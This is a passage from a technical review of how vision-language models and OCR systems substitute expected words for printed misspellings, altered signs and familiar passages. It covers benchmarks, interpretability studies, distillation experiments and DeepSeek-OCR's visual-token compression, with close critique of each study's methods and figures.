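The obvious remedy is to tell the model what to do. Lee and colleagues extended their instruction with a warning that the document might contain typos, scrambled words or random characters, and a request to transcribe everything as it appears without fixing any words. The WER added by each kind of misspelling fell by roughly 30% to 50%:

| Model | Instruction | Clean WER | Scrambled | Look-alike | Random |
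|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-4B | Standard | 0.29% | +2.04 | +2.05 | +1.69 |
| Qwen3-VL-4B | Do not correct | 0.66% | +1.07 | +1.33 | +1.13 |
| Qwen3.5-4B | Standard | 0.25% | +1.48 | +1.63 | +0.74 |
| Qwen3.5-4B | Do not correct | 0.34% | +1.04 | +1.10 | +0.50 |

These rows are comparable only with one another. Under the standard instruction, Qwen3-VL-4B lost 3.31 points on scrambled pages in the main experiment but 2.04 here, and Lee and colleagues do not explain the difference. This difference is larger than the benefit of the new instruction, so comparing the 1.07-point loss under the new instruction with the 3.31 from the main experiment would make the benefit look more than twice as large as it is.

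The instruction also helped on random strings, which the model could not have been correcting, so it may work partly by making the model more careful with odd text and the text around it. Comparing the share of rewriting before and after adding the instruction would settle this, but Lee and colleagues report only the overall error.

They then turned on the models' reasoning mode and kept the new instruction. One model produced no reasoning text and the other produced only empty blocks, so the run doesn't show whether reasoning helps and is effectively a repeat of the instruction test. Qwen3-VL-4B got slightly worse on altered pages, at +1.21 for scrambled text, and results for Qwen3.5-4B were mixed. The clean WER of Qwen3-VL-4B returned to 0.29%, which suggests that the earlier rise to 0.66% was at least partly noise.

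Cheng and colleagues compared the "Thinking" and standard versions of Qwen3-VL and found that the reasoning versions were no better at copying misspelled words. At 8 and 32 billion parameters, the reasoning versions rewrote misspelled words, instead of copying them, 17 to 18 percentage points more often than the standard versions. At 235 billion there was no difference. In one case the 8-billion reasoning version repeated the printed "uher" in its reasoning, expressed doubt about it, and answered "usher", while the standard version copied the word. The versions are separately trained models, so reasoning may not be the cause of the difference.

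Kawakatsu and Ishiyama found the same limits to instructions. Telling a model to copy the equation even if it is wrong reduced corrections in all ten open VLMs, but six still corrected well above chance, and two lost more than 5 points of accuracy on true equations. *When Low CER is Not Enough* (2026) shows that correction can be inconsistent even within a single model, which corrected one misspelling and left another alone on typewritten pages from a Uruguayan archive.

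Training helps more. In the distillation study, ordinary fine-tuning raised the share of altered words that Qwen3.5-2B preserved on CHAOS-Bench from 4% to 38%. GRPO, a reinforcement learning method, raised it to 51%, and the study's own method added another 8 points. The model's score for general document parsing also rose, from 80 to about 91 with GRPO. *MonkeyOCRv2* instead trained the vision encoder to reconstruct its input image. This added 2.6 points on the same benchmark, presumably because it made the encoder keep fine detail that recognising whole words does not require.

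Narrow training can make a model worse at other transcription, though. When Kawakatsu and Ishiyama fine-tuned three models on 3,000 equations, all three became 14 to 24 points worse at transcribing other handwritten mathematics, and only one fell below their threshold for correcting. Mixing general expressions into the training data prevented the decline, but then none of the three fell below the threshold.

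### Product codes in real documents

All of FaithC4 is synthetic, so Lee and colleagues added a test on 150 real PDF documents about product compliance. The task was to find every ASIN, Amazon's ten-character product code, such as B0CNSR37BD. Like FaithC4's random strings, these codes don't resemble familiar words, so errors are misreadings, omissions or inventions rather than spelling corrections.

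The FaithC4 experiment compared two set-ups. In the first, five small VLMs were given the page images and asked to list the codes. In the pipeline set-up, one of seven OCR systems transcribed the pages, and Claude Sonnet 4.5, a much larger commercial model from Anthropic, extracted the codes from the text. The score is F1, which penalizes both missed and false codes.

| Set-up | Median F1 | Best | Worst |
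|---|---|---|---|
| OCR, then Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 93.5% | MinerU2.5-Pro, 99.1% | PaddleOCR-VL-1.5, 74.5% |
| VLM directly from the image | 68.6% | Qwen3.5-4B, 93.8% | Qwen3-VL-4B, 35.3% |

Lee and colleagues attribute the pipelines' lead to separating reading from understanding. The comparison cannot support that, because the pipelines used a far stronger model for understanding. The direct models have 2 to 4 billion parameters, and one of them may have read a code perfectly but failed to list it, or listed some other number as an ASIN. A fair test would also give Claude Sonnet 4.5 the page images, or have the small models transcribe first and then extract. The lack of a prior does not explain the pipelines' ranking either. Tesseract came sixth of the seven, behind four OCR-specialised VLMs that all lost more than it did on FaithC4's English pages.

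The codes provide a check on the benchmark. Across the 12 systems in both experiments, those with larger WER losses on random strings in FaithC4 also found fewer codes, with a rank correlation of −0.76. Part of this correlation reflects the gap between the two set-ups, since the five direct models also had the five largest losses on random strings. Within each set-up, the correlation is weaker, at about −0.6, and is based on only five direct models and seven other systems. Qwen3-VL-4B is the clearest exception to the pattern, with a moderate loss of 1.33 points in FaithC4 but the lowest score on the codes.

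## Altered signs and familiar passages: expected words in place of printed ones

FaithC4 puts its misspelled words on full pages, where the rest of the sentence helps to predict each one. A sign has little or no sentence around it, so if a VLM reads the usual word from an altered sign, the error must come mostly from the word itself and the scene. Shu, Lin and colleagues tested this in *When Semantics Mislead Vision* (NeurIPS 2025) by editing photographs. They changed MOTEL to MMOTEL and PULL to PULLa, and models such as Qwen2-VL still answered with the original words.

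Shu and colleagues call this semantic hallucination, meaning an answer that makes sense but contradicts the visible letters. The term covers rewriting a printed word, such as reading MMOTEL as "MOTEL", and also answering with a word that isn't in the image at all, such as "Berlin".

Two edited signs illustrate the failure but do not show how often it happens. Shu and colleagues therefore also sorted the text in two existing test sets, OCRBench and ICDAR 2015, into meaningful words and meaningless strings. The models did worse on the meaningless strings. Some of that gap may be due to visibility rather than expectation, because meaningless text in ordinary photographs is often a serial number or a fragment of a half-hidden word, which can be harder to see than a shop name.

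### A benchmark of meaningless text

Most scene-text benchmarks consist largely of clear, meaningful words, which a model can often guess correctly. Shu and colleagues built TextHalu-Bench to make guessing less useful. They picked 1,740 samples from seven public datasets, favouring isolated numbers, incomplete words and rare strings. The samples include photographs of licence plates, roads and industrial parts.

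The score is the average F1 of two tasks. The first is to list the words in an image, where a word counts only if it matches exactly, apart from capitalization. The second is to answer multiple-choice questions whose wrong options are look-alikes ("0" for "O"), similar words ("apple" for "apole") or other words from the same picture. People scored 96.8.

| Model | Released | Score | Score with the correction method |
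|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5 | 2023 | 21.4 | |
| LLaVA-NeXT | 2024 | 27.9 | 28.5 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 2024 | 43.2 | |
| GPT-4o | May 2024 | 45.3 | |
| Mini-Monkey | August 2024 | 46.5 | 50.6 |
| Qwen2.5-VL (3 billion parameters) | January 2025 | 48.3 | 53.8 |

All of these models are old by late-2026 standards, so their scores are weak evidence of how current systems read signs. But the failure persists, as commercial models from 2026 still corrected some of the false sums in Kawakatsu and Ishiyama's handwritten arithmetic.

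The gap between 45.3 and 96.8 also doesn't measure how much models rewrite text. Shu and colleagues deliberately included covered text, low contrast and unusual lettering, and F1 penalises a missed word or a misread character as much as a restored spelling. TextHalu-Bench has no set of equally hard images with meaningful words, so it can't show how much of the difficulty comes from the lack of meaning.

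### Layers that favour the printed word

Shu and colleagues then asked where in the network the wrong word wins. For each wrong answer, they found the first token that departs from the correct text. A language model normally turns only the output of its last layer into word probabilities, but researchers can apply the same final step to any earlier layer to see which token that layer favours. This technique is called the logit lens. For each layer ℓ, they computed the wrong token's share:

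$$S_\ell = \frac{P_\ell(\text{wrong token})}{P_\ell(\text{wrong token}) + P_\ell(\text{correct token})}$$

A value near 1 means that the layer strongly favours the wrong token. Some intermediate layers favoured the correct token, even though the model went on to write the wrong one.

They also measured how much each layer attends to the text, as the share of attention among visual tokens that goes to tokens inside the text area. Layers that attend more to the text tend to favour the correct token. Across layers, the two measures had rank correlations between −0.68 and −0.80 in Qwen2.5-VL and Mini-Monkey on three benchmarks.

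Shu and colleagues read this as a sign that good attention prevents the error. The correlation only weakly supports that, because it compares layers within failed answers, not failed answers with successful ones. The last layer favours the wrong token almost by definition, since the model wrote it, so any quantity that happens to fall towards the end of the network would tend to show a negative correlation too. Attention is also not enough to prevent the error. When Lee and colleagues probed Qwen3-VL-4B, its attention to a word rose when the spelling was odd, but it still rewrote some of the words.

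### Borrowing from an earlier layer

An intervention can test the idea more directly. Shu and colleagues changed how the model computes its answer, without any training, in four steps.

1. In the last layer, they measure how much attention the tokens of the question pay to each visual token, and keep the 128 visual tokens with the most. These mark roughly where the text might be.
2. Some visual tokens attract attention whatever the question is, apparently because the network uses them to store general information about the image. The attention of such tokens should change little between the first layer and the last, so the method discards the stable ones.
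3. It picks the layer ℓ* that attends most to the remaining tokens.
4. It mixes a little of that layer's output, *H*, into the output of the last layer, and the model chooses its next token from the mixture:

$$\hat{H} = 0.9\,H_{\text{last}} + 0.1\,H_{\ell^*}$$

The method raised Qwen2.5-VL's score on TextHalu-Bench by 5.5 points and Mini-Monkey's by 4.1. LLaVA-NeXT, which reads text poorly, gained 0.6. Scores on six other benchmarks changed by −0.1 to +3.9 points, so the method did little or no harm to the models' reading of ordinary text. Still, it closed only about a ninth of the 48.5-point gap between Qwen2.5-VL and people on TextHalu-Bench.

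Two control experiments support parts of the account. Replacing the estimated text area with the output of a text detector gave Mini-Monkey almost the same score (50.4 against 50.6), so the estimate seems good enough. Choosing a layer at random worked less well than choosing the one that attends most to the text. This is better evidence for the role of attention than the correlation is.

In an earlier version of the paper, Liu, Shu and colleagues (2025) varied the weight of the borrowed layer and found that 0.1 worked best overall. Weights of 0.6 or 0.8 tended to improve listing words but worsen answers to questions about them. The last layers evidently add something useful for understanding text, even when it interferes with copying. The method also makes each answer about a third slower.

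The same version compares the method with two more familiar remedies. The researchers fine-tuned the models on about 10,000 images in which an editing tool had inserted, deleted or swapped characters. These edits are close to the failure they wanted to fix, but the training added only 1.0 point on TextHalu-Bench for Mini-Monkey and 0.8 for Qwen2.5-VL. Asking the model to check its first answer against the image added 0.3 and 0.2. Fine-tuning helped far more on CHAOS-Bench, perhaps because that test counts only altered words. TextHalu-Bench also counts text that the models cannot make out, and learning to copy odd spellings would not help with that.

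### Reciting a familiar passage

When copying a page from a famous book, a model can predict the next word almost perfectly from the text it has already written. Suppose a page prints Dickens's line as "It was the best of times, it was the worst of tides". A model that has seen the novel many times in training may write "times". This error is harder to notice than a corrected misspelling, because "tides" is an ordinary word and the copy reads as a reader would expect.

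In *PAR*, an ACL paper from July 2026, Yao, Liao and colleagues describe this as reciting instead of reading, and they built a dataset called GlitchText to probe it. A probe for recitation needs printed wording that differs from the familiar wording, as in the Dickens example. Their main finding is that models rely considerably less on the image as their output gets longer.

One of two possible causes of this is that attention to the image gets diluted. Within an attention head, the weights a new token gives to everything before it add up to 1. The number of visual tokens is fixed while the transcript grows, so the image may get a smaller share of the total.

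The passage itself also becomes more predictable. In the odds calculation for "prbolem", a strong enough prior could outweigh the image, and a familiar passage can make the prior very strong. Suppose, using invented numbers, that the image favours "tides" over "times" by 10,000 to 1. If the preceding words favour "times" by only 100 to 1, the model writes "tides". But if the model has already written eleven words of the famous sentence, they might favour "times" by 1,000,000 to 1. The combined odds then favour "times" by 100 to 1, even though the visual evidence is no weaker.

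*Why LVLMs Are More Prone to Hallucinations in Longer Responses* (Zheng, 2025) points to the second explanation for free-form answers about images. Changing the image or the preceding text made hallucinations appear earlier in the answer, which suggests that the apparent effect of length is partly an effect of context. Free-form answers differ from transcripts, which have only one correct continuation. A simple test for transcripts would be to print the same altered passage at the top of one page and the bottom of another. If length alone were the problem, the model would recite more at the bottom.

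Models may recall text even without preceding words. *LiveOCRVQA*, by Liu, He and colleagues, tested 21 models on stylised lettering that people can read, using 385 new images that were less likely to have appeared in training data. Many of the models fell back on memorised text or learned patterns of font and layout. For example, a model might recognise the style of a logo and supply the name that usually goes with it.

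### How PAR intervenes

Like the method for signs, PAR (Positional Perturbation and Attention Recycling) changes the computation while the model is running and needs no training.

Positional perturbation acts on the way the model represents word order. Many language models use rotary positional embeddings, which treat pairs of numbers in a token's vectors as points on a plane and rotate them by an angle that grows with the token's position. For tokens at positions *m* and *n*, each pair then contributes to the attention score in proportion to

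$$\cos\big(\varphi + (m-n)\,\theta\big)$$

where θ is the rotation per position and φ depends on the content of the two tokens. Attention can therefore depend on how far apart two tokens are. Yao and colleagues add structured noise to the angles (phases), so the term inside the cosine becomes φ + (*m* − *n*)θ + δ, with a small disturbance δ. This slightly distorts the distances between tokens.

The aim is probably to weaken the cue for verbatim recall, which depends on an exact sequence of preceding words, by blurring that sequence. But a model also needs position information to keep its place on the page, so too much noise could make it skip or repeat lines. Yao and colleagues report that performance on standard benchmarks holds up.

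The other part, foveal attention recycling, is named after the fovea, the area of sharpest vision in the eye. It first detects when the model is overconfident in the language prior's predictions, then shifts some attention from elsewhere to the important regions of the image. If a token gave 0.9 of its attention to earlier text and 0.1 to the image, moving 0.3 across would leave 0.6 and 0.4. The printed letters then have more influence on the next word at the points where recitation is most likely.

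Yao and colleagues report that PAR reduces CER by 12% and helps most with long contexts. Their abstract gives this figure without naming the baseline or the test set, though the natural comparison is the same model without PAR. If the reduction is relative, a CER of 10% would fall to 8.8%. If it is 12 percentage points, the original CER must have been at least 12%, which is plausible only on pages designed to provoke recitation. The reduction also doesn't show how many recited words PAR corrected, since CER includes misreadings, omissions and loops too.

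### Giving one model a stronger language side

The evidence that a language prior causes copying errors has so far come mostly from comparing different systems. Tesseract and Qwen3-VL differ in architecture, size and training data, so a difference in their errors could have many causes. In *LINGUDISTILL*, Irawan, Fuadi and colleagues (2026) instead changed how strongly a language model influenced the training of a single VLM.

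Training a language model to handle images tends to erode its language skills, and the researchers wanted to restore them, not to study copying. Their VLM, nanoVLM, has 460 million parameters and contains a small language model called SmolLM2. They used the original SmolLM2, from before it was combined with a vision encoder, as the teacher in distillation, a method that trains one model (the student) to imitate the probabilities of another.

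The teacher was a text model and could not process images itself. In attention, the network compares each token's query with the keys of other tokens to decide how much of each token's value to use. The teacher computed its own queries but took its keys and values from the student at every layer. Since these contained information from the image, the teacher's predictions could depend on the image as well.

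For each token, the training loss combines imitation of the teacher with prediction of the correct answer:

$$\mathcal{L} = \alpha\,T^2\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\text{teacher}_T \,\|\, \text{student}_T\big) + (1-\alpha)\,\mathrm{CE}\big(\text{student},\ \text{correct token}\big)$$

KL measures how far the student's probabilities are from the teacher's, and CE (cross-entropy) penalises a low probability for the correct token. The temperature *T* flattens both sets of probabilities before the comparison, so less likely alternatives count for more. In the main version, LinguDistill, α was 0.7 on question-answering data that depends mostly on language and 0 on documents and other text-reading data, so on documents the model trained only on correct answers.

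The comparison model trained without a teacher, but it started from the same nanoVLM checkpoint and used the same data, learning rate, frozen vision encoder and number of steps (4,000). The two models' scores on the 1,000-question OCRBench differ as follows.

| OCRBench task | Questions | Without teacher | LinguDistill | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Regular printed words | 50 | 48 | 47 | −1 |
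| Artistic lettering | 50 | 45 | 46 | +1 |
| Warped text | 50 | 44 | 40 | −4 |
| Digit strings | 50 | 42 | 38 | −4 |
| Handwritten words | 50 | 36 | 30 | −6 |
| Handwritten mathematics | 100 | 52 | 46 | −6 |
| Random letter strings | 50 | 46 | 39 | −7 |
| Questions about text in scenes | 200 | 150 | 140 | −10 |
| Questions about documents | 200 | 116 | 90 | −26 |
| Finding a named field in a document | 200 | 147 | 84 | −63 |
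| Total | 1,000 | 726 | 600 | −126 |

LinguDistill, trained with a teacher, failed on 11 of the 50 random strings, while the comparison model, trained without one, failed on 4. The two were almost equal on regular printed words. The gap between words and random strings was eight items with a teacher and two without. Both models used the same images and vision encoder, so the difference must come from what the teacher changed.

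Irawan and colleagues inspected 172 questions that only the comparison model got right. Their clearest example of rewriting is the string PEAEC, which LinguDistill read as "peace". They attribute all such errors to a stronger language prior, but their other examples are less convincing. "meltiid" became "meltid" and "eeorGg" became "gg", neither of which is an English word. In handwriting, the model read "beer" as "6er" and "both" as "6.4", whereas a language prior should favor real words. The 11 failures are therefore misread random strings, only some of which are rewrites. With 50 items and a single training run for each version, chance could also explain part of the difference between 4 and 11.

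### Language skill and copying skill

Only the teacher differs, so the experiment is closer to causal evidence than a comparison of unrelated models. It shows that distillation from a text model damaged copying, but given the scores for the other versions, it does not quite show that better language ability was the cause. The language score below is the average on three text-only tests.

| Version of nanoVLM | Text-only language score | OCRBench total |
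|---|---|---|
| Original checkpoint | 44.4% | 760 |
| Further training, no teacher | 38.2% | 726 |
| Teacher used on all data | 38.8% | 452 |
| LinguDistill (teacher on language data only) | 44.4% | 600 |

The original model had the same language score as LinguDistill but answered 160 more OCRBench questions correctly, which suggests that stronger language ability alone does not spoil copying. The version trained with a teacher on all data, including documents, was by far the worst at reading text, although its language score barely rose.

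A better explanation is that the teacher changed the student's balance between language and image. The teacher was trained only on text, so a student that imitates it can learn to favor likely words without learning to check them against the page. This balance could also explain why Gemini-3-Flash copied FaithC4's misspellings so well.

Irawan and colleagues also ran a weaker and a stronger form of selective distillation, which scored 601 and 598 on OCRBench. The damage therefore did not grow with the teacher's strength over this range. Language scores also hardly changed, so these runs don't show whether more language skill would have reduced accuracy further. Nobody has yet repeated the experiment on a larger model.

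### How copying turns into paraphrase

The largest losses in the table are on documents, where LinguDistill often answered with text from the wrong part of the document rather than misspelling the right text. When asked for the date on a receipt, it gave the store's opening hours, and when asked for the total, it gave the subtotal of 13.40 instead of 14.20. Finding a named field accounts for half of the total drop, so failing to find the right location caused more of the loss than rewriting the text did.

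In other cases, the model seems to have found the right text and reworded it. It gave 5.04 as "5" and 25.9 as "25", and shortened "21–49 years of age" to "21–49 years". The last would satisfy most people as an answer to a question, but it would be an error in a transcript. Some other examples that Irawan and colleagues list as paraphrase look more like errors in locating the text. "Program staff" became "nutrition health director", a different group of people, and "$506 million" became a number from another cell of the table.

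Irawan and colleagues trace the rewording to the teacher's training on abstractive text. An abstractive answer restates the source in new words, as a summary does, whereas an extractive answer copies a span of it. In abstractive training data, the correct next word is often a shorter or more common alternative to the word in the source. A model trained this way learns to give some probability to every acceptable restatement.

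Distillation passes those probabilities on to the student. Suppose the printed word is "resolved" and the teacher gives "resolved" 90%, "solved" 9% and "fixed" 1%. Ordinary training on the correct token rewards only "resolved". Distillation trains the student to match all three probabilities, and a high temperature gives the smaller two more weight. At the *T* of 4 used here, the three become 53%, 30% and 17%. The student learns that the alternatives are nearly as good as the printed word, which is true when summarizing but not when copying.

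LinguDistill was distilled from its teacher only on language-heavy data but still reworded text in documents, and the tendency apparently carried over from one kind of task to the other. Many general-purpose VLMs learn to answer, summarise and transcribe in one network, so they could acquire the same tendency without distillation. However, OCRBench questions require only short answers, and nobody has measured how often a model paraphrases like this when it transcribes a full page.

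### Heads that read, and how deep reading happens

Another way to study these errors is to find the parts of the network that extract text from images. In 2025, Baek, Chang and colleagues introduced the term "OCR heads" for the attention heads that do this, in *How Do Large Vision-Language Models See Text in Image?*. They found that many heads take part, and that they have different properties from the heads that retrieve passages from ordinary text. This seems to conflict with *From Retrieval to Recognition*, which found that many of the heads behind full-page transcription also find and copy ordinary text. The studies used different models and tasks, so both could be right.

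In *Using OCR Heads to Verbalize Image Semantics*, Feucht, Krojer and colleagues (2026) looked at what OCR heads do when an image contains no text. To find these heads, they placed random English words on photographs, asked four models to transcribe them, and used the logit lens to score each head by how strongly its output favoured the right word. When they replaced the output of the top-scoring 10% of heads with an average value, the models could no longer read the words. Removing the same number of random heads from late layers did less damage.

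They then made the same heads in Qwen3-VL-8B attend to a bird's wing, and the model wrote "feathers". When the question was about an animal in the picture, the top heads attended to the animal rather than the text. So these heads turn parts of an image into words whether those parts show letters or objects, and are not specialised for reading.

This may be one way that models come to replace printed words with expected ones, though nobody has tested it. A head that translates images into words from the model's vocabulary can output "peace" directly, but not "PEAEC", which the model must assemble from fragments. Feucht and colleagues used only common single-token words, so their experiment cannot show how the heads behave with a non-word.

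*Where Vision Becomes Text* located reading in the network by changing its activity. The researchers compared the activity on images with and without their text, found the main directions of the difference at each layer, and removed them while the network answered questions. If a layer carries the text along those directions, the model should stop being able to read.

In Qwen3-VL-4B, a single direction accounted for 72.9% of the difference at layer 17 of 36. Reading accuracy on everyday scenes fell most, by 69.6 points, when the researchers removed the directions at layer 18. The largest drop in InternVL3.5 was 75.3 points at layer 2, and in Phi-4 it was 44.3 points at layer 8, a quarter of the way through. The drop may peak later in Qwen3-VL because its DeepStack method adds image features at several layers.

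The depth of the most sensitive layer also depends on the material. In Qwen3-VL-4B, it was layer 18 on everyday scenes, layer 30 on OCRBench and layer 4 on infographics. In the smaller Qwen3-VL-2B, it was near the end of the network on all three. Even within one model family, there is no single "reading layer" that a fix could target.

The same study switched off 93 heads in Qwen3-VL-4B that attended more to text than to background. Reading accuracy fell by only 8.2 points, compared with 2.1 points for 93 random heads. Feucht and colleagues removed a similar share of heads, chosen by their output rather than their attention, and the models could no longer read at all. The tasks and exact models differ, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that attention to the text is a poor guide to which parts of the network carry the word. That may be one reason why Shu and colleagues' method, which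 chooses its layer by attention, brings only a small gain.

Both interventions establish that certain heads or directions are necessary for reading, because the model cannot read at all without them. Reading "MMOTEL" and writing "MOTEL" is a different failure. To explain it, researchers would have to compare cases where the same model copies an altered word with cases where it restores the usual one, and then change the outcome by changing a specific component. They would also need random strings as a control, to tell a weaker tendency to write familiar words from a general change in how well the model reads.

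## Pages compressed into few visual tokens: DeepSeek-OCR on nonsense text

In the experiments on misspellings and signs, a strong language prior could outweigh letters that were clearly visible in the image. Weak image evidence also gives the prior more influence. Some engineers deliberately weaken that evidence by giving the language model fewer visual tokens per page, because the model's computation grows much faster than the length of its input.

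DeepSeek-OCR, an open-weight model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, compresses pages into few visual tokens. Wei, Sun and Li (2025) presented it in *DeepSeek-OCR* as an experiment in optical compression, which means turning text into an image so that a model can process it as fewer tokens. They hoped that a chatbot could one day store the older parts of a long conversation this way.

### Fitting a page into 64 tokens

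The encoder cuts the image into patches of 16 × 16 pixels, so an image of 1,024 × 1,024 pixels gives 4,096 patch vectors. A small network first compares patches, mostly within local windows. Two further layers then merge each 4 × 4 block of vectors into one, which leaves 256, whereas Qwen3-VL's connector merges only 2 × 2 blocks. A larger network relates the 256 vectors to one another before they reach the language model. Each visual token therefore covers a square of 64 × 64 pixels, and the number of tokens depends only on the image size.

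Take an A4 page with 1,000 text tokens, which is roughly 750 English words or 4,500 characters. In the smallest mode, called Tiny, the compression ratio is

$$\frac{1{,}000\ \text{text tokens}}{64\ \text{visual tokens}} \approx 15.6$$

The two larger modes add blank space to make the page square, so some of their tokens cover only that space. An A4 page is 0.707 times as wide as it is high, which leaves 256 × 0.707 ≈ 181 useful tokens in Base mode. Tiny and Small stretch the page to fill the square, which distorts the letters but wastes no tokens.

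| Mode | Image size in pixels | Visual tokens | Tokens covering the page | Text tokens per useful visual token | Characters per useful visual token |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tiny | 512 × 512 | 64 | 64 | 15.6 | 70 |
| Small | 640 × 640 | 100 | 100 | 10.0 | 45 |
| Base | 1,024 × 1,024 | 256 | 181 | 5.5 | 25 |
| Large | 1,280 × 1,280 | 400 | 283 | 3.5 | 16 |

In Tiny mode, one visual token has to represent about 70 characters, or roughly a line of a book. The scanned page in the Qwen example had about one visual token per character. A visual token is a long vector, so it could in principle hold a whole line, but the encoder has to learn to store the letters in it and the language model has to learn to read them back.

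If the packing is imperfect, the vector might encode only that a word is long, starts with "p" and has a tall letter near the end. The prior would then count for more in the odds calculation for "prbolem". In an ordinary sentence, usually only one sensible word fits, so the transcript can still be right. Context doesn't help in this way with a misspelling or an unusual name.

Wei and colleagues measured the effect on 100 English pages from the Fox document benchmark, each containing 600 to 1,300 text tokens. Precision, roughly the share of the output that matches the page, was about 97% at compression ratios below ten. It fell to 59.1% near twenty, but that figure comes from only four pages.

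The ratio doesn't determine the score on its own. Tiny mode reached 96.5% on the shortest pages, at a ratio of 10.5, while Small mode reached 91.5% on pages of 1,000 to 1,100 tokens, at a ratio of 10.6. Wei and colleagues suggest that longer documents score lower because their layouts are more complex and their text blurs when the image shrinks. *Visual Text Compression as Measure Transport* (2026) makes a similar point about the whole method, that the ratio counts the tokens removed but doesn't measure the information lost.

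### Taking the context away

High precision on ordinary English doesn't show how much of the text the language model filled in. Liang, Ying and colleagues tested this in *Visual Merit or Linguistic Crutch?* (January 2026) on 112 Fox pages, some as long as 2,500 tokens. They rendered each page's text as a new image for a baseline, then altered the text and rendered it the same way.

One alteration replaced important words with absurd but plausible-looking ones, such as "breadflutter" for "butterfly". Others swapped two letters or shuffled all the letters in a tenth of the words. The most extreme replaced every word with two to ten random letters in mixed upper and lower case. This table gives the average precision.

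| Text on the page | Tiny | Small | Base |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original wording | 88.0% | 95.2% | 97.9% |
| Absurd replacements | 76.8% | 91.6% | 97.3% |
| Two letters swapped in 10% of words | 78.1% | 88.1% | 93.8% |
| All letters shuffled in 10% of words | 76.7% | 86.6% | 94.0% |
| Random letter strings | 19.8% | 42.1% | 61.7% |

The absurd words lowered the score by 11.2 points in Tiny mode and 0.6 in Base mode, as expected if the model relies on a sentence's meaning when it can't make out the letters. In Base mode, which has four times as many tokens as Tiny, the model could read the text with little help from its meaning.

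Broken spellings hurt Base mode more than absurd words did. If the score counts whole words, a loss of 4.2 points when 10% of the words have swapped letters means that Base got up to four in ten of those words wrong. The model wrote "already" for "ayreadl", and it turned "eepetadr", a shuffled "repeated", into "expected". It also changed "Squeaker", one of the absurd replacements, to "Square". (On FaithC4's scrambled pages, the successor model DeepSeek-OCR-2 lost about 2.5 points.)

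When pages are grouped by length, some results make little sense. In Tiny mode, absurd words reduced precision from 64.5% to 1.9% on pages of 1,400 to 1,500 tokens, but raised it from 13.7% to 40.6% on pages of 2,400 to 2,500. In Small mode, precision on the longest pages was 50 points higher with nonsense text. The likely reason is that these groups contain few pages. Wei and colleagues counted 100 Fox pages between 600 and 1,300 tokens, which leaves about 12 for the six groups above that, so one failed page can change a group's average substantially.

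The main result holds without them. Weighting the seven shorter groups by those page counts gives a drop from 91.6% to 80.9% in Tiny mode, or 10.7 points instead of 11.2. The shuffled text has a second irregularity, as the table for 5% of words has the same group figures as the table for 10%. The averages differ, and the group figures fit the 10% average, so the 5% breakdown is probably a copying mistake.

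### Why random strings are an unusually hard test

The random pages produce the most extreme results, but removing context isn't the only change. The decoder has to build "qUtjpy" from several tokens, as it would "prbolem", and get every one right. If the random pages have as many words as the originals, they also contain far more text tokens, so their true compression ratio is well above that of the original pages.

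Mixed case makes random strings harder to transcribe. In many typefaces, "c" and "C" or "w" and "W" differ only in size, and spelling conventions normally indicate which one was printed. Those conventions don't apply to a random string, so the model has to infer each letter's height from an image in which a whole line may share one visual token.

Scoring may also exaggerate the collapse. If one wrong letter makes a whole word count as wrong, and the strings average six letters, then a precision of 61.7% in Base mode corresponds to reading about 92% of the individual letters correctly:

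$$0.92^6 \approx 0.61$$

By the same calculation, the model reads about 76% of letters correctly in Tiny mode. This assumes that errors are independent and that the score counts words, which Liang and colleagues do not specify. A model with that accuracy is still getting a lot of information from the image.

### Other systems on the same pages

Liang and colleagues then gave the original and random pages to other systems. The figures below are averages over all page lengths.

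| System | Original wording | Random strings | Points lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| PaddleOCR-v5 | 94.4% | 89.5% | 4.9 |
| MonkeyOCR (3 billion parameters) | 97.4% | 80.0% | 17.4 |
| DeepSeek-OCR, Base | 97.9% | 61.7% | 36.2 |
| GOT-OCR2.0 | 98.0% | 57.7% | 40.3 |
| Qwen2.5-VL (72 billion parameters) | 98.7% | 56.8% | 41.9 |
| Qwen2.5-VL (7 billion parameters) | 98.1% | 46.9% | 51.2 |
| dots.ocr | 97.4% | 46.3% | 51.1 |
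| DeepSeek-OCR, Small | 95.2% | 42.1% | 53.1 |
| HunyuanOCR | 97.8% | 38.0% | 59.8 |
| DeepSeek-OCR, Tiny | 88.0% | 19.8% | 68.2 |
| MinerU | 8.9% | 3.7% | 5.3 |

PaddleOCR-v5, a traditional system from the same family as PP-OCRv6, scored lower than most of the generative models on ordinary text but higher than all of them on random text, so the random pages were readable. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the language prior, though, because traditional systems enlarge each line before recognising it, while Tiny mode shrinks the whole page to 512 pixels.

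From this comparison, Liang and colleagues conclude that traditional pipelines are far more robust than end-to-end models, which write the text directly from the image. Their evidence for pipelines comes from only one system. MinerU, the other pipeline, failed on ordinary text too, for a reason unrelated to language. Its layout detector treated the whole image as a single text box.

MonkeyOCR is also hard to classify. Liang and colleagues list it as end-to-end, but Wei and colleagues put the 1.2-billion-parameter version among the pipelines. If it also reads the page in separate pieces, that may explain why it kept 80% of its precision on random text. The useful distinction may then be whether a system sees the text at a large size.

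More visual tokens helped within DeepSeek-OCR, but the number of tokens doesn't explain the differences between models. In a separate benchmark of real documents, Wei and colleagues recorded an average of 3,949 visual tokens per page for the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5-VL. It may have used fewer on the pages of Liang and colleagues, but probably still many more than the 256 of DeepSeek-OCR's Base mode, which scored 15 points higher on random text. As with Gemini-3-Flash in FaithC4, a model's training seems to matter as much as the amount of image it receives.

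### Texts of 8,000 to 10,500 tokens

Liang and colleagues also tested how much text the model could handle. They had GPT-5.1 write five stories of 5,000 words, repeated each one until it filled about 20,000 tokens, and rendered excerpts of increasing length as images. Precision fell to zero by 8,500 tokens in Tiny, Base and Large modes, and by 10,500 in Small mode.

The output went wrong much earlier. At 2,500 tokens, Base mode changed the names of a character and a street and added "second-hand" before "bookstore". At 3,000 it opened with an invented sentence about the growth of the internet, and at 3,500 it fell into a repetition loop. By 8,000 it was describing the text as a placeholder for an image, and after that it produced only HTML tags.

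They attribute the failures to the limited amount of text that visual tokens can hold. This explanation fits the errors at 3,000 tokens but fits the final collapse poorly. Large mode has more than six times as many visual tokens as Tiny mode, so it should cope with much longer texts, yet both reached zero at the same length. The collapse may be due to training length, since Wei and colleagues trained the model on sequences of 8,192 tokens and a transcript of 8,500 is longer than any it learned to write. The repeated stories are another possible cause, because a decoder can easily lose its place when the same passage occurs twice.

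### Is most of the accuracy hallucination?

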